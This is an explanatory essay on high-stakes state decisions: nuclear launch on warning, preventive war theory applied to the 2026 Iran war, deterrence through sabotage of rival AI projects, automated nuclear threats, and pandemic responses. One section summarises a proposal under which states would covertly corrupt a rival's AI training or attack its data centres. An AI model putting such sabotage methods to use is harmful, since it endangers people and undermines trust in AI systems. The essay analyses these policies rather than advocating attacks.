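Nobody has studied a president actually making this decision, so the political scientist Sharon Weiner and the physicist Moritz Kütt built a virtual-reality simulation of it. They called it the Nuclear Biscuit, after the card that holds the president's identity code. Participants take the oath of office, hear that missiles are on the way, and have a few minutes to respond before the attack destroys America's land-based missiles. Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security says Weiner and Kütt collected their data from Princeton students and Washington policy professionals between September and December 2021.

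Press reports say that 79 people took part and 90% chose to strike back. This fits Kütt's own description, quoted in ISPR's *'15 minutes to save the world'*, that most people "picked an escalatory option" and very few decided not to respond. But Riles's interview with Weiner, *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, puts the share who launched at two-thirds. The two figures may cover different groups of participants. Weiner and Kütt (2025), in *Nuclear Biscuit*, deposited transcripts of what participants did and said, but their summary of the data gives no totals. It seems safe to say that most people launched, but not to quote either percentage as the result.

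It is also hard to say how many participants chose badly, because the simulation ends before anyone learns what happens next. Weiner said they wished they knew more but felt pressure to decide anyway. They may also have felt they were expected to launch missiles because the game was about launching them.

The list of options probably mattered as well. It offered three strikes, so participants had to think of refusing by themselves. Weiner later tested this in a survey experiment, described in Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*. More people declined to launch when the list included an explicit option not to, including some who would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths. Without that option, those people apparently wanted to hold back but didn't think of refusing or didn't feel free to.

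### Training the president or changing the situation

Changing the list of options is therefore one of the easiest reforms. *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, by Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente, recommends printing "do not launch" and "pause and verify" on the same page as the strike options and in the same format. It also recommends that leaders practise weighing the consequences in advance. Presidents seem to get little such practice. Dan Karbler, a retired general quoted in New Politics, believes that Ronald Reagan was the last president to take part in a launch exercise.

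A president who had rehearsed would at least know that he can wait and that false alarms happen, but training would not give him more evidence during those seven minutes. Better equipment might give him a little more time. IDA, a research institute that works for the Pentagon, has suggested tougher sensors, clearer displays, and plans for assessing the damage after an attack, so that a president who waits can still respond sensibly.

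Requiring a second person's consent would change who decides. Presidents' subordinates have occasionally tried to arrange something like it. In 1974 the defense secretary, James Schlesinger, was so worried about President Nixon's behaviour that he told officers to check any launch order with him or with Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state. A president who wants to use nuclear weapons first usually has time for the consultation that Daniel Post recommended to NTI.

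Requiring a second person's consent to a launch would be most useful against a reckless president. It would help less after a warning of attack, and least if the warning were a convincing false alarm. The second person might not be reachable in time, in which case the rule would in practice forbid launch on warning. Even if reached, that person would see the same screens as the president, so a computer fault could mislead both of them, just as it could set off both sensors.

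Fail-safe reviews aim to prevent false alarms. They are independent, periodic inspections for ways that nuclear weapons could be used by accident, by mistake or without authority. A good review might have found before November 1979 that test software could reach a live display. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) calls for new reviews in every nuclear-armed country, partly because AI is now entering systems that support nuclear decisions. Reviews can't find every fault. The Pentagon fixed the cause of the November alarm, but a different part failed seven months later. In the example above, halving the rate of false alarms would only raise the probability that a single alarm on a calm day is real from 1% to 2%, but it would also halve the number of times a false alarm could lead someone to make a terrible mistake.

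Sharing launch plans would help with alarms like the one in 1995. The United States has proposed that the five long-established nuclear powers notify one another of ballistic missile launches, but the five had not agreed by mid-2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction*.

### The dispute over ending launch on warning

Ending launch on warning would do more than any of these reforms, because the president would then have no urgent decision to make during a false alarm. In *Loose cannons*, Blair (2020) argued that the United States should give up launch on warning and the first use of nuclear weapons, and build a command system that could survive an attack and then order retaliation.

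The case for keeping the option to launch on warning is that it deters attack. Harold Brown argued in 1970, before he became defense secretary, that the possibility of a prompt launch made attacking American missile fields risky and unattractive, since Soviet warheads might hit empty silos. A directive from President Reagan said the United States should not rely on launch on warning but should leave Soviet planners uncertain about it. *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* (Ford 2010) surveys the arguments for and against the option. Officials have also warned that if both sides took their missiles off alert, they might race to put them back on alert during a crisis and make it worse.

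Wright thinks the option to launch on warning adds almost no deterrence. By his 2015 count, an attack that destroyed all 450 American land-based missiles would still leave about 1,050 warheads on submarine missiles. It is hard to imagine a Russian leader who would be deterred by 1,500 warheads but not by 1,050. He adds that there would be no race to put missiles back on alert if war plans no longer included launching them on warning.

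His argument is strong if the attack is on the silos but weaker if it is on Washington, because the submarines would survive but might never receive an order. IDA considers an attack on the national leadership the most worrying case for decision time. But the survivable command system that Blair wanted is an alternative to prompt launch, and it would deal with that threat without requiring anyone to trust a seven-minute-old warning.

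If a mistaken launch and a real attack would be about equally disastrous, launch on warning makes the country safer only if it prevents attacks more often than it causes mistaken launches. For example, if it lowered the yearly chance of a Russian attack by 1 in 100,000 but added a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistaken launch, it would make nuclear war more likely. Nobody can measure either probability. But with so many warheads at sea, the reduction in the chance of attack is probably very small, and the record of false alarms is a good reason to doubt that the added chance of a mistaken launch is even smaller.

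The United States could also keep some of the deterrent effect after giving up the policy, because as long as the missiles could physically launch within minutes, Russian planners could not be certain that they wouldn't. For the same reason, a promise alone would do little to reassure Moscow, and a president could break it in a crisis. Physical changes that delay a launch would be more convincing, but they bring back the worry that countries would race to reverse them.

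Presidents have far more time to decide whether to keep missiles ready to launch on warning than to decide whether to launch them. George W. Bush warned as a candidate that keeping so many weapons on high alert created unacceptable risks, and Barack Obama called for a smaller role for prompt launch in American planning. Each then served eight years as president and left the missiles ready to launch on warning. The National Security Archive suggests they may have wanted to avoid a conflict with the Pentagon.

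## Preventive attack and the incentives good judgement cannot remove

A state with good advice, accurate estimates and plenty of time may still choose war, for example because it correctly expects a rival to grow stronger and then demand more. An attack meant to stop this, when the rival is not about to attack, is called a preventive attack.

War between well-informed states is puzzling because it destroys things that both sides want. Two states that agree about who would probably win could divide what they are disputing roughly as a war would, and save the lives and money. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two main reasons why they sometimes fight instead.

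Rival states each know things about their own forces and resolve that the other doesn't, and each can gain by hiding or exaggerating them. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff gave his own side an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about the balance of forces but couldn't correct the Russian mistake, because the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims of strength, and proving them might have given away the plan of attack. Better Russian judgement might have prevented this war.

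Fearon's second answer is the commitment problem, in which a deal would benefit both sides but fails because one side cannot bind itself to keep it. The two sides may therefore fight even when both judge everything correctly.

### A worked example

Suppose states A and B both want a province that yields 1 unit of benefit a year, and only this year and next matter. If they fight this year, A has a 70% chance of winning, and the winner keeps the province for both years. By next year B will have rearmed, and A's chance will have fallen to 30%. Each side would lose 0.2 units of benefit by fighting a war.

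If A attacks now, it gets 0.7 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.2 on average. To prevent the attack, B can give A all of this year's benefit, which is worth 1. But B will set the terms next year, and it will offer A only 0.1, because that is all A could then expect from a war (0.3 − 0.2). Peace is therefore worth at most 1.1 to A, so A attacks.

War gives B 0.3 × 2 − 0.2 = 0.4, so the two states get 1.6 between them out of a possible 2. If A instead received 0.7 each year and B received 0.3, A would get 1.4 and B 0.6, which is more than either would get from war. B would agree to that deal today, but next year it would have no reason to give 0.7 to a rival that would settle for 0.1, and no court could enforce the deal. According to Fearon, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, not because it expects an invasion.

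Raising the cost of war makes peace the better choice for A only if the cost exceeds 0.4. If the cost rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the value of fighting now falls to 1.1, but the value of peace also falls, to 1.0, because A's threat to fight next year becomes worthless. At a cost of 0.5, fighting is worth 0.9 to A and peace is worth 1.0.

Now suppose that peace would also let B acquire a decisive technology, and this would lower the value of peace to A by more than 0.1. Peace is then worth less than 0.9 to A, so A is again better off attacking. A more severe worst case can therefore cause a war between two states that have judged everything correctly, even when the war is destructive.

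That last step assumes that an attack would certainly keep the technology from B. If it had only a 50% chance of succeeding, the loss would have to be above 0.2 to justify attacking, and if it would make no difference, no loss could justify it.

The example also depends on who sets the terms next year. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) uses a version in which the declining state makes the offers. With the numbers above, A could then demand 0.5 next year, because B would get only 0.5 by fighting. Peace would be worth up to 1.5 to A, so it wouldn't attack. More generally, Powell shows that war follows when power shifts so far and so fast that the gains from peace can't make up for the shift.

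B could also prevent the war by limiting its own growth. If it rearmed only enough to leave A with a 50% chance next year, peace would be worth 1 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 1.3 to A, which is more than A gets by fighting. Fearon notes that a rising state can have good reason to give up some of its new strength. But A has to be able to see that B has limited its growth.

### Where better judgement still helps

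A leader can also see a commitment problem where none exists. If A believes it has a 70% chance of winning this year but the true figure is 60%, fighting is really worth 1.0 and peace 1.1. An error of ten percentage points is enough to cause a needless war, and the officials in Friedman's survey made much larger errors. Fearon also suspected that leaders reason poorly about relative strength. A rival's refusal to back down is often a sign that it is stronger than expected, but he knew of no clear case in which a leader had drawn that conclusion during a crisis.

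Learning more about an adversary doesn't always make war less likely, though. Powell points out that in the 1930s Britain was unsure how much Hitler wanted and made a series of concessions to find out. As the British government learned more, it became more willing to fight. A few days before the war began, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east, he could see no way of accommodating him.

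Most real cases probably mix misjudgement with a commitment problem. The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon is more cautious about 1914. German leaders feared the growth of Russian power, and Russia could not have credibly promised to restrain itself in the Balkans later. But they also seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, so the fear of decline made them more willing to gamble but was not the only cause of the war. More accurate expectations in Berlin might have prevented the war even though the commitment problem was real.

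Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* introduces work by Debs and Monteiro, whose account of the Iraq war appears above. They argue that most shifts in power large and fast enough to be dangerous come from a decision to arm, as when a state builds a nuclear weapon. If rivals could see every such decision, the threat of attack would usually deter states from arming. If a state can arm in secret, its rivals may attack on suspicion, even when it isn't arming.

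### The attack on Iran in 2026

The United States and Israel have attacked Iran's nuclear programme twice. In June 2025 they bombed it for 12 days, and on 28 February 2026 they began a much larger war, which the American government called Operation Epic Fury. President Trump's address that day, printed in full in the Associated Press's *Trump urges Iranians to ‘take over your government’* (2026), gave both immediate and preventive reasons. He cited "imminent threats", but he also said that Iran had tried to rebuild its nuclear programme and was developing missiles that could soon reach the United States, and that "we're doing this for the future".

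Trump had other aims too. He told Iranians to take over their government once the bombing ended. The White House's *President Trump’s Clear and Unchanging Objectives Drive Decisive Success Against Iranian Regime* (2026) lists four objectives: destroy Iran's missiles and missile industry, destroy its navy, stop its allied militias from attacking others, and guarantee that it never gets a nuclear weapon. Critics in Congress had been asking for days why Trump had not explained the need for a war, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

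Before the first attack, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, a short step from the roughly 90% that weapons need. The Korea Times' *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (2026) says this was enough for ten weapons if enriched further, and that no other country had enriched uranium so highly without building a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, called this a serious concern but had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating.

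American intelligence did not support the claim that Iran had since tried to rebuild them. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told senators in prepared remarks on 18 March 2026 that Iran had made no effort to restore its ability to enrich uranium after the June strikes, and that cement closed the entrances to the bombed underground sites (ODNI, *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*, 2026). She added that Iran could use its existing technology to begin developing a usable intercontinental missile before 2035 if it chose to. According to Al-Monitor's *Gabbard* (2026), however, she gave senators conflicting assessments of whether Iran had tried to rebuild.

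If her prepared remarks were right, the commitment problem only weakly supports attacking in February. When power shifts slowly, the declining state can wait. In the example above, if A's chance of winning fell only from 70% to 60%, peace would be worth up to 1.4 to A, and attacking immediately would be worth 1.2. The United States could have watched for signs of rebuilding and attacked later at nearly the same odds.

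The best argument that the shift could have been fast is that nobody outside Iran knew where all the uranium was. The IAEA lost track of Iran's centrifuges, which enrich uranium, after the United States withdrew from the 2015 nuclear deal in 2018. A hidden plant with a stock of 60% uranium might quickly produce material for a bomb. The day before the June attack, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, apparently in tunnels that the bombing left mostly intact. But bombs can destroy hidden uranium only if the attacker knows where it is and the bombs can reach it.

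Inspections would have been the natural way to find out, but the attacks ended most of them. Inspectors had access to all of Iran's declared nuclear sites until June 2025. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that they have not returned to the bombed sites since, and that in the most recent quarter they inspected only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr. An attack that delays a weapon can also make it harder to tell whether the target is still building one, which creates a reason for the next attack.

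### What the attack has achieved so far

The damage to Iran has been severe. The first strikes killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. In October the head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, said he saw no sign that Iran had tried to repair its damaged nuclear sites, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. Lopez's *Trump* reported that in early April Trump was already promising to complete all the military objectives "very shortly".

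But the uranium is still missing. In March, Grossi thought that slightly more than 200 kilograms of it was probably in the Isfahan tunnels. In August, experts quoted in Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) warned that Iran might still have enough uranium for up to ten bombs after further processing. By November, the IAEA was "increasingly concerned" about the Isfahan enrichment plant, which it had never inspected, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

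The war has also done a great deal of harm and has not ended. Iran says it will keep the Strait of Hormuz, the main route for oil out of the Persian Gulf, closed until the United States meets seven conditions. American forces are blockading Iranian ports. CBS News' *Live Updates* reports that at least 19 ships came under attack in or near the strait between 1 and 27 November, and that oil costs over 30% more than before the war. Trump says the blockade works so well that he doesn't need a deal, while Iran's top security official says Trump lacks the courage to admit defeat. On 4 December Trump said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes.

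These results don't by themselves show that the decision was bad, but Iran had threatened to close the strait for decades, so leaders could have foreseen much of this harm. On the public evidence, the nuclear argument for attacking in February was weak. Secret intelligence might have made it stronger, and someone who mainly wanted to destroy Iran's missiles or bring down its government would weigh the results differently.

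The talks since then show a commitment problem on both sides. Associated Press' *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) describes a memorandum the two governments agreed on in June, under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, says fighting resumed 15 days later. Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared* reports that Washington now wants written guarantees that Iran will eliminate its enriched uranium and never resume enrichment. Araghchi asks what use an agreement would be if it broke down two months later.

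Fearon's work suggests that the uranium is so hard to bargain over because some concessions change what each side can demand next. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands, largely because it thought Stalin would use them to press for more, and the two countries went to war. If Iran gave up its uranium, it would lose much of its bargaining power and have only an American promise to protect it from another attack. The United States would likewise have only an Iranian promise if it ended the blockade first. Araghchi is willing to discuss the uranium but insists on keeping it in Iran, according to Arab News' *Trump says he wants ‘real deal’ with Iran*.

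Inspections are stuck for the same reason. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed while it faced military threats. Inspectors would reassure Washington, but their findings could also help someone choose targets. More accurate estimates on either side would not remove this difficulty. Trading concessions in small steps might reduce it, because neither side would have to risk much on a single promise. For example, Iran could dilute part of the uranium under inspection each time the United States lifted part of the blockade.

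### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

Advanced AI might shift power further and faster than a nuclear weapon would. The concern is mostly about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly every task. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's two explanations to a race to build it. It concludes that both, especially the commitment problem, add significantly to the risk of war before one state succeeds. The leading state could promise to share the benefits and leave its rivals alone, but once it had superintelligence, perhaps nobody could make it keep its word.

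*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a way to manage this danger called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The name is modelled on mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers don't attack because each could destroy the other in return. Under the scheme, a state that tried to dominate the world through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals could begin by spying and secretly corrupting the AI system's training. If that failed, they could openly launch cyberattacks on the power supply or cooling of the project's data centres and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres.

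Hendrycks and his co-authors think this threat already exists to some extent, because large AI projects are hard to hide and easy to damage. To make it more stable, they suggest that states spell out how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities, and let rivals see enough to know that nobody is racing ahead. In the worked example, B would stop short of the decisive technology because it knew A would wreck the project, and A would then have no reason to attack.

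Debs and Monteiro's argument suggests this could work when a state can see what its rival is building. The state can then attack only when it needs to, and the rival knows this and holds back. Satellites can find a data centre, but they can't show what the computers inside are doing or whether researchers have found a more efficient method. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that spies could miss a dangerous project or mistake a harmless one for it. A miss would let the project succeed, and a false alarm could lead one nuclear power to attack another.

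It is also unclear how much sabotage would achieve. Suppose a rival's superintelligence and a nuclear war would each do a state 100 units of harm, and that bombing the rival's data centres carries a 5% chance of nuclear war. The expected harm from attacking is then 5 units. If the attack has a 50% chance of stopping a real threat, it is worthwhile when the probability that the threat is real is above 10%, because 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 5. If it has only a 10% chance of success, the threshold rises to 50%. If the chance of success is 5% or less, the attack is never worthwhile. The rival could make success very unlikely by keeping copies of its AI systems at several secret sites.

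Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research institute, criticised the proposal in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). A state that relies on sabotage has to strike first, on the basis of a forecast, against a rival that has not attacked anyone. This is an important difference from nuclear deterrence, in which a state threatens to retaliate and never has to act as long as nobody attacks. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). Their case is stronger for quiet computer sabotage, which a state can stop or deny, than for bombing.

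RAND's earlier work also gives reasons to doubt that states will attack over AI soon. *Striking First* (Mueller et al., 2006) treats the appeal of an early attack as depending mainly on how certain the threat is and how much a state gains by striking first. For AI, both the threat and the gain are very uncertain. Zachary Burdette and colleagues at RAND concluded in 2025 that AI could contribute to a major war in several ways but probably wouldn't cause one.

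Doubt about superintelligence may help keep the peace. A leader who isn't sure that it is close, or that it would be decisive, has little reason to bomb a nuclear power. Better forecasts might remove that doubt, as better knowledge of Hitler did in Britain. They would make war less likely if they showed that a rival's project was harmless, but they could make an attack more tempting if they showed that it was months from a decisive lead and the states didn't already have a way to limit it that both could verify.

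### Automated nuclear threats

States can sometimes commit to a threat even when they cannot commit to a promise. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe, because carrying it out would probably destroy the state that made it. A leader could make it more believable by handing the launch decision to a machine and telling the other side.

*Out of the Loop* (2025), by the political scientists Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz, reports survey experiments on British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia and threatens to use nuclear weapons. Automated threats could seem more credible than threats that left the decision to people, and could make participants more willing to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz don't recommend automated systems. They warn that a government might adopt one because it works as a threat, even though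 it would raise the risk of nuclear war.

A hypothetical scenario can't show what a government would do in a real crisis. The other side would also have to believe that the system existed and that nobody could switch it off, and a state has a strong incentive to bluff about both. The Soviet Union kept its semi-automatic Perimeter system secret, so Perimeter could not have strengthened Soviet threats in this way.

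Fearon notes that a declining state would have no need to start a preventive war now if it could commit itself to fight later. Suppose A in the worked example could guarantee that it would fight next year unless it received 0.3. B would concede that much, because it would keep 0.7, while a war would leave it with 0.5. Peace would then be worth 1.3 to A instead of 1.1, and A wouldn't attack.

But suppose A makes this guarantee with an automatic nuclear system, and A would lose 100 in an accidental nuclear war. Without the guarantee, A would attack and get 1.2, which is only 0.1 less than it gets with the guarantee, so a malfunction risk above 1 in 1,000 would outweigh the gain. Officials could easily misjudge such a small probability. Even if they correctly put it at 1 in 2,000, A would gain on average while B and everyone else bore a risk they had not accepted. If B then built the same kind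 of system, A would lose much of its advantage, and either system could start a nuclear war by accident.

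## State decisions on pandemics and biological weapons

A president who gets a missile warning has minutes to respond and usually knows who would have fired. A health minister who hears of an unusual pneumonia has days or weeks, but may not know how the disease spreads, how deadly it is or where it came from. More evidence arrives every day, so the minister can always justify waiting. But if the disease is spreading exponentially, we can roughly calculate how much harm waiting will do.

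In evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), a modeller from Imperial College London estimated that the epidemic was doubling every 3.7 to 4.2 days in mid-March 2020. If 10,000 people catch the virus today and daily infections double every four days, about 34,000 people will catch it on the same day next week (2^(7/4) ≈ 3.4) and about 113,000 a week after that.

A late start also makes restrictions last longer, because epidemics usually shrink more slowly than they grow. *Johnson's contribution to the Discussion of 'Statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response'* (2025) found that deaths in England fell by about 28% a week under the lockdown of early 2021. At that rate, it takes nearly four weeks to undo one week of growth. This is only a rough guide to 2020, since by 2021 the virus spread more easily and vaccination had begun. Still, a government that is going to need restrictions anyway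 gains nothing by postponing them, though it may turn out not to need them.

### The swine flu vaccinations of 1976

In early 1976 a flu virus infected several hundred soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. The physician Harvey Fineberg told WNYC Studios that one of them died after leaving his sickbed for a forced march. The virus was a swine flu of the type that scientists blamed for the 1918 pandemic. In March President Gerald Ford announced that the government would vaccinate every American.

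More than 40 million people got the vaccine, but the disease never reappeared. In December the government stopped the programme because doctors had linked the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, which often paralyses people and sometimes kills them. The next health secretary asked Fineberg and the political scientist Richard Neustadt to find out what had happened. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) describes delays, legal trouble and a steady loss of trust in the health authorities.

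The decision to vaccinate may have been sound even though the pandemic never came. Experts' private estimates of the chance of a pandemic apparently ranged from 2% to 20%, though nobody gave Ford a number. Later studies found about one extra case of Guillain-Barré for every 100,000 people vaccinated, and roughly one patient in twenty died. Vaccinating the whole country would therefore have killed about 100 people. If the vaccine would have saved 50,000 lives in a pandemic, vaccinating everyone could be expected to save more lives than it took as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 0.2%, a tenth of the lowest estimate.

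But the government had a third option. Russell Alexander, a member of the advisory committee, suggested making the vaccine and storing it until a dangerous pandemic was clearly under way. Neustadt and Fineberg found that he spoke so mildly that some colleagues barely remembered the suggestion. Suppose a stored vaccine would have saved only 30,000 of the 50,000 lives, because many people would have caught the flu before their injection. Vaccinating everyone in advance would then have saved 20,000 more lives than storing the vaccine, and the threshold rises to about 0.5%.

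That is still below 2%, so on these numbers Ford's plan was defensible in March. By October, when the injections began, the southern hemisphere had gone through a winter without an outbreak, and the probability had presumably fallen a long way. The government had decided in March both to make the vaccine and to inject it, but only the decision to make it was urgent. Alexander had also wanted to know what new information would change the committee's mind. Nobody settled on an answer, and because Ford had promised on television to vaccinate everyone, he needed a very good reason to stop.

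### How Britain decided late in 2020

British leaders made the opposite mistake in 2020. In November 2025, Heather Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the COVID-19 inquiry, published her report on the main decisions of the UK's four governments. Her statement *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance* describes their response as "too little, too late" and calls February 2020 "a lost month". All four governments knew that in a reasonable worst case the virus could infect up to 80% of the population. *Government response to COVID-19 was ‘too little too late’, inquiry concludes* (Ireland, 2025) reports that Prime Minister Boris Johnson did not chair a meeting of the government's emergency committee until 2 March. On 16 March the government advised people to avoid contact with others, and on 23 March it ordered them to stay at home.

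Part of the delay came from scientific caution. On 11 February, Imperial College's modellers published an estimate of the share of infected people who die. The official modelling committee didn't report one until March, because it wanted comparable estimates from several independent groups. Comparing radar with satellite data takes minutes and can prevent a nuclear war, but cross-checking the fatality estimates took almost three weeks, during a month when acting on a rough estimate would have caused fairly little disruption.

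Ministers also hadn't decided what they wanted to achieve. Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, found that the governments' first objectives were so vague that their scientists couldn't advise on when restrictions should begin. After the first lockdown, the UK government aimed to keep R, the average number of people each infected person infects, below 1, but it didn't say how many infections it would tolerate. Angela McLean, a senior government scientist, called this "only half a strategy".

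Advice reached Johnson in roughly the siloed form Jost describes. The health department argued for restrictions and the Treasury for reopening, and at first nobody had the job of comparing the health, economic and social effects of each option. Johnson therefore seemed to face a choice between lives and the economy. Hallett thinks this hid the possibility that early, strict measures could have helped both by making later ones unnecessary. A Covid-19 Taskforce in the Cabinet Office eventually brought the advice together, and Hallett recommends that all four governments design such a body before the next emergency.

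She also describes a "toxic and chaotic" culture at the centre of government. An internal review in May 2020 recorded reports of hostile ways of working and of colleagues talking over or ignoring junior women. Johnson changed his mind so often that his staff called it "trolleying". In September 2020 scientists recommended a short lockdown, called a circuit breaker. On the morning of 18 September the head of the civil service thought Johnson was coming round to the idea, but by the evening Johnson had gone back to local restrictions. He announced a national lockdown on 31 October, six weeks after the first advice. The Institute for Government, a research institute, points out that some of these lessons concern people who have since left office, but others, such as those about the narrow range of views in cabinet, apply more widely.

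The evidence that this culture made decisions worse is mostly testimony from people who worked in it. The Inquiry's comparison of four governments is too small to be conclusive, but it shows that including more people didn't guarantee speed. The Welsh cabinet took a full part and mostly decided by consensus, yet it waited from 5 to 23 October to bring in the restrictions its advisers wanted, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, and Wales had the highest age-adjusted death rate of the four nations from August to December. In Scotland, a small group around the first minister made the decisions, often without other ministers. It imposed strict local measures quickly, and cases grew more slowly that autumn.

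### Whether a week would have saved 23,000 lives

The Inquiry's best-known estimate is that locking down one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July 2020, a reduction of 48%. The estimate comes from a model in Knock and colleagues' paper, *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*.

| Timing of the first lockdown | Modelled deaths in England to 1 July 2020 | Range |
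|---|---|---|
| One week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900–38,400 |
| As it happened | 48,600 | |
| One week later | 132,800 | 91,900–180,700 |

The range in the first row means that the saving could have been anywhere from about 10,000 to 33,000 lives, even if the model is right. In February 2026 the UK's Office for Statistics Regulation objected that the Inquiry's executive summary had said modelling "established" the figure. Its *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* also pointed out that the model had moved the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier as well as the lockdown, so the figure was not for an earlier lockdown alone. The Inquiry's secretary accepted in his reply, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, that "established" was too definite, but stood by the finding that the lockdown came a week too late.

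Other critics doubt that the lockdown turned the epidemic around at all. In *Inferring UK COVID‐19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data* (2021), Wood used the dates of deaths to infer that fatal infections were probably already falling before 24 March. In *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (2024), Wood and colleagues added that an early version of the Knock model held transmission constant before lockdown. Such a model can't detect a fall that began when people started staying at home voluntarily, so its estimate of the lockdown's effect will include that fall. Johnson, a mathematician unrelated to the prime minister, replied that a lockdown can still save many lives after infections peak, by making them fall faster. If deaths in early 2021 had fallen by 10% a week instead of 28%, more than twice as many people would have died over the following three months.

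Wood's argument counts against the claim that only a legal order could have stopped the virus, but much less against the claim that Britain acted late. If voluntary measures were enough to make infections fall, advising people to stay at home a week earlier would have saved many lives and perhaps made the lockdown unnecessary, which Hallett thinks is conceivable. A second modelling study, *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, found that introducing all the measures a week earlier would have prevented 34,000 deaths by 1 June and cut the time in full lockdown from 69 days to 35.

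None of these figures covers the whole pandemic, in which 227,000 people died in the UK, according to the BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths*. Knock and colleagues warned that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave unless the autumn restrictions had also come earlier.

Even the low estimate supports acting sooner. Suppose an unnecessary week of lockdown costs £10 billion in lost output, and a necessary one saves 10,000 lives, which the government values at £2 million each. Locking down a week early is then worthwhile if the probability that it is necessary exceeds 10/(10 + 20), or 33%. By 13 March it was clear that there were several times as many cases as officials had thought, so the probability of a large epidemic was far above 33%. This calculation leaves out the harm to children's education and people's mental health, but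 starting a week earlier would reduce those harms too if it shortened the lockdown.

### What ministers could no longer choose

Some options were no longer available by the time ministers met. In February 2020 Britain had too few tests to measure how far the virus had spread, and its contact-tracing system was too small for a pandemic. With better judgement, ministers could have advised people to stay at home and ordered more tests sooner, but they could not have recruited and trained thousands of contact tracers in a fortnight.

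South Korea had those options because of an earlier failure. An outbreak of MERS, a related disease, killed 38 people there in 2015, and the government then arranged to approve new tests quickly in an emergency. By the end of February 2020 it could test more than 10,000 people a day, and it never ordered the whole country to stay at home. Britain had planned mainly for influenza. According to Civil Service World's *covid inquiry groupthink and churn fuelled uk governments poor pandemic response*, the Inquiry's first report blamed this partly on groupthink and found that officials changed jobs so often that departments lost the lessons of earlier emergency exercises.

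Tests and stockpiles depend on earlier decisions, which ministers usually make when no outbreak is in the news. Preparation therefore requires good judgement, although the two also compete for money. Ministers who judge well may be out of office by the time an outbreak comes.

### The Soviet programme after the 1972 ban

Some biological dangers exist because states chose to create them. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, making and stockpiling biological weapons. The Soviet Union helped negotiate it, signed it, and then greatly expanded its secret weapons programme. Biopreparat did much of the work while posing as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. By the late 1980s the programme employed tens of thousands of people.

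Soviet misjudgement of the United States played some part in this. President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969, but many Soviet officials thought the announcement was a trick. American intelligence may have encouraged this belief. It used double agents to pass Moscow false information about chemical weapons, and the former diplomat Raymond Garthoff believed that it did the same with biological ones. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, said he was convinced that the Americans were cheating until he toured their old sites in December 1991 and found no weapons programme.

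Fear of a hidden American programme could explain some defensive research, or even a small reserve of weapons, but not plants that could make agents by the tonne, or why the Soviet programme continued after a senior scientist defected in 1989 and Britain and the United States privately confronted Mikhail Gorbachev. Leading biologists had told the Kremlin that genetics had military uses, partly because this brought money to a science that Stalin had crippled. The Biological Weapons Convention also had no inspections, so cheating carried little risk. It seems likely that the programme was mostly deliberate policy, and that the mistaken belief about America made it easier to approve and to justify to the people who worked on it.

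Mutual visits could have corrected that belief twenty years earlier. But the Soviet Union couldn't propose them without exposing its own laboratories.

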